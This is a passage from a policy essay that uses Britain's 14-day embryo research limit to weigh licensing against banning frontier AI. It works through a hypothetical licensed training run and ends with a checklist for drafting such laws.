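The 14-day limit has held, but for its first 25 years it barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. The law firm Bristows, in *Human embryo research*, dates the techniques that made this feasible to 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than for technical reasons.

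Some of the pressure to extend the limit has come from the regulator, the HFEA, which recommended raising it to 28 days in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and others want more work on the first 14 days before any extension, but the authority decided that the case for change was stronger (*HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*). Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council, has warned that Britain risks "falling behind" in fertility research if its rules do not keep pace (BioNews, *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*). The council arranged a citizens' summit of more than 100 people (2026) to discuss the rule, and in early December its *Public dialogue* page still listed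 the 14-day limit as current law.

Critics of AI licensing would expect pressure from both a sympathetic regulator and foreign competition. But because the statute sets the limit, the HFEA could only recommend a change. If Parliament had let the HFEA set the limit, scientists could probably study embryos for 28 days by now.

AI lacks several features that made this limit work. A day is always the same length, but developers get more out of each computing operation every year. Embryologists know when day 14 will arrive, but nobody knows when in training a model will acquire a forbidden ability. Keeping an embryo past the limit would also bring little profit and would not endanger the public. Even with embryos, technology has begun to get around the legal definition. Scientists can build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which PoliticsHome lists among emerging technologies, and the Act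 does not clearly cover them.

### Whether licensing leads to a ban or prevents one

People who want to restrain AI disagree about whether a ban or licensing should come first. In *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued for starting with conditional rules, such as those in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He argued that a workable pause needs stated conditions for stopping and resuming, and that governments could more easily enforce conditions companies had already accepted. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that regulators first need registration and reporting so that they can see what developers are doing. Under ControlAI's 2024 plan, the officials enforcing the prohibitions would have similar knowledge because they would also license ordinary models.

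Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these policies gave a rosy and misleading picture of the risks. A government license could mislead people even more, since it would carry official approval. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time in 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs should have no exceptions, even for governments or militaries. Bernie Sanders worries more about who controls the rules, and said in the statement quoted by Stan that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own. A company that has paid for a license also has a reason to oppose a later ban, just as Eric Patashnik's work suggests it would defend the licensing law.

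The embryo case gives some support to both sides. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research, but its opponents later delayed it until parliamentary time ran out. Supporters of research founded a campaign called Progress. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected clinics and laboratories. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue.

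Voluntary licensing gave Britain five years of records and inspections before the HFEA existed, as Hubinger's argument would predict. It probably also made embryo research more respectable, which is what opponents of licensing fear. Other things had changed too. Days before the vote, doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease, so MPs could see a benefit that had been hypothetical in 1985.

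But licensing did not prevent the cloning ban of 2001. Many scientists supported that ban because they wanted to study cloned cells, not produce cloned babies. Licensed researchers seem to defend the work they want to do and willingly give up the rest. This is a problem for plans to license AI now and ban superintelligence later, because some AI companies openly want to build superintelligence. Hubinger's route has also run into trouble, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when no legislature had yet made it law.

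It is therefore better to enact the ban before licensing starts, or in the same law. A government needs time to hire inspectors, but it doesn't need all of them to find the largest data centers. The British experience also suggests putting the ban in the statute, because a ban enforced only by refusing licenses can disappear when a court narrows the regulator's powers.

### One training run under a combined law

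Suppose a law forbids superintelligence and any system that can automate AI research without human direction. It requires a license for training runs from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, forbids larger runs and allows smaller ones without a license. A developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. On 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, this would take about 35 days.

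Existing proposals would treat this run differently. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid it, because it is 30 times the treaty's limit. Sanders and Casar would require a charter. The run would be well below Aguirre's cap, but the developer would have to report it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover it.

Under the combined law, the developer applies for a license by submitting a safety case and details of its chips, security and planned tests. Officials check the number of chips against the suppliers' records. They then have to decide whether the finished model would fall under the ban, and this is the first point where the boundary between license and ban could fail. Suppose the test for automated research consists of 100 tasks that normally need a human researcher, and the law forbids any model that completes 80 of them unaided. The developer's last model completed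 50. Its best forecast for the new one is 65, but the result could be anywhere from 50 to 85, so the officials can't tell whether the model they are licensing would be legal.

If the developer has to prove that the model will stay below 80, regulators refuse permission. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, the developer could train an equally capable model a little more than a year later with just under 10^25 operations, without needing permission. The law could at least stop developers from staying under the limit by training on a larger model's answers if it used Aguirre's accounting method, which also counts the computation used to prepare the training data.

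The officials could instead approve the run on condition that the developer stops to test the model after 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations, on about days 12 and 23. Aguirre describes chips that would perform only as much training as a regulator had licensed and then need new permission to continue, which could enforce these stops automatically. If the model completes 60 tasks at the first stop and 82 at the second, the developer will have an illegal system even though its license is valid.

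The law should require the developer to stop at that point, secure the model and report it within a day, and should protect the developer from prosecution if it does. But the regulator has a reason to be lenient, because it approved the run. If it decided that the developer had marked three of the 82 tasks too generously, the score would fall to 79 and the model would be legal. The tests should therefore be marked by somebody who did not issue the license.

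Suppose instead that the model finishes training with a score of 75 and the regulator approves its release. A customer might then connect a thousand copies that check one another's work, and together they might complete 85 tasks. Nobody has trained anything new, so no compute threshold applies. To cover this, the release license would have to limit how customers run the model or require the developer to keep testing such combinations.

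A developer that never applied for a license could be convicted of training without one, based on records showing that the training run used 10,000 chips for 35 days. Proving that the model could complete 80 tasks would probably require the model itself, which the developer might have deleted. If the penalties matched those in the embryo Act, the developer could destroy the evidence of a ten-year offense and accept conviction for a two-year one. The obstruction penalty in ControlAI's draft has the same weakness.

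### A checklist for a draft law

These seven questions apply to a ban, a license or a combination of the two.

| Feature | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Can a developer tell before starting whether its project is free, licensed or forbidden? | The answer depends on what the finished model can do |
| Decider | Who grants licenses, and who can change the ban? | The same officials do both |
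| Evidence | What must an applicant show, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | Officials keep the standard secret |
| Detection | How would inspectors find a developer that never applied? | They rely on developers' own reports |
| Penalty | Would a developer lose more by breaking the law than it could gain? | Hiding a violation costs less than admitting it |
| Research | Can a scientist get a quick, binding answer before starting work? | The only way to find out is a criminal trial |
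| Exit | What finding would relax the ban, and who would vote on it? | The ban ends when an office opens or a date passes |
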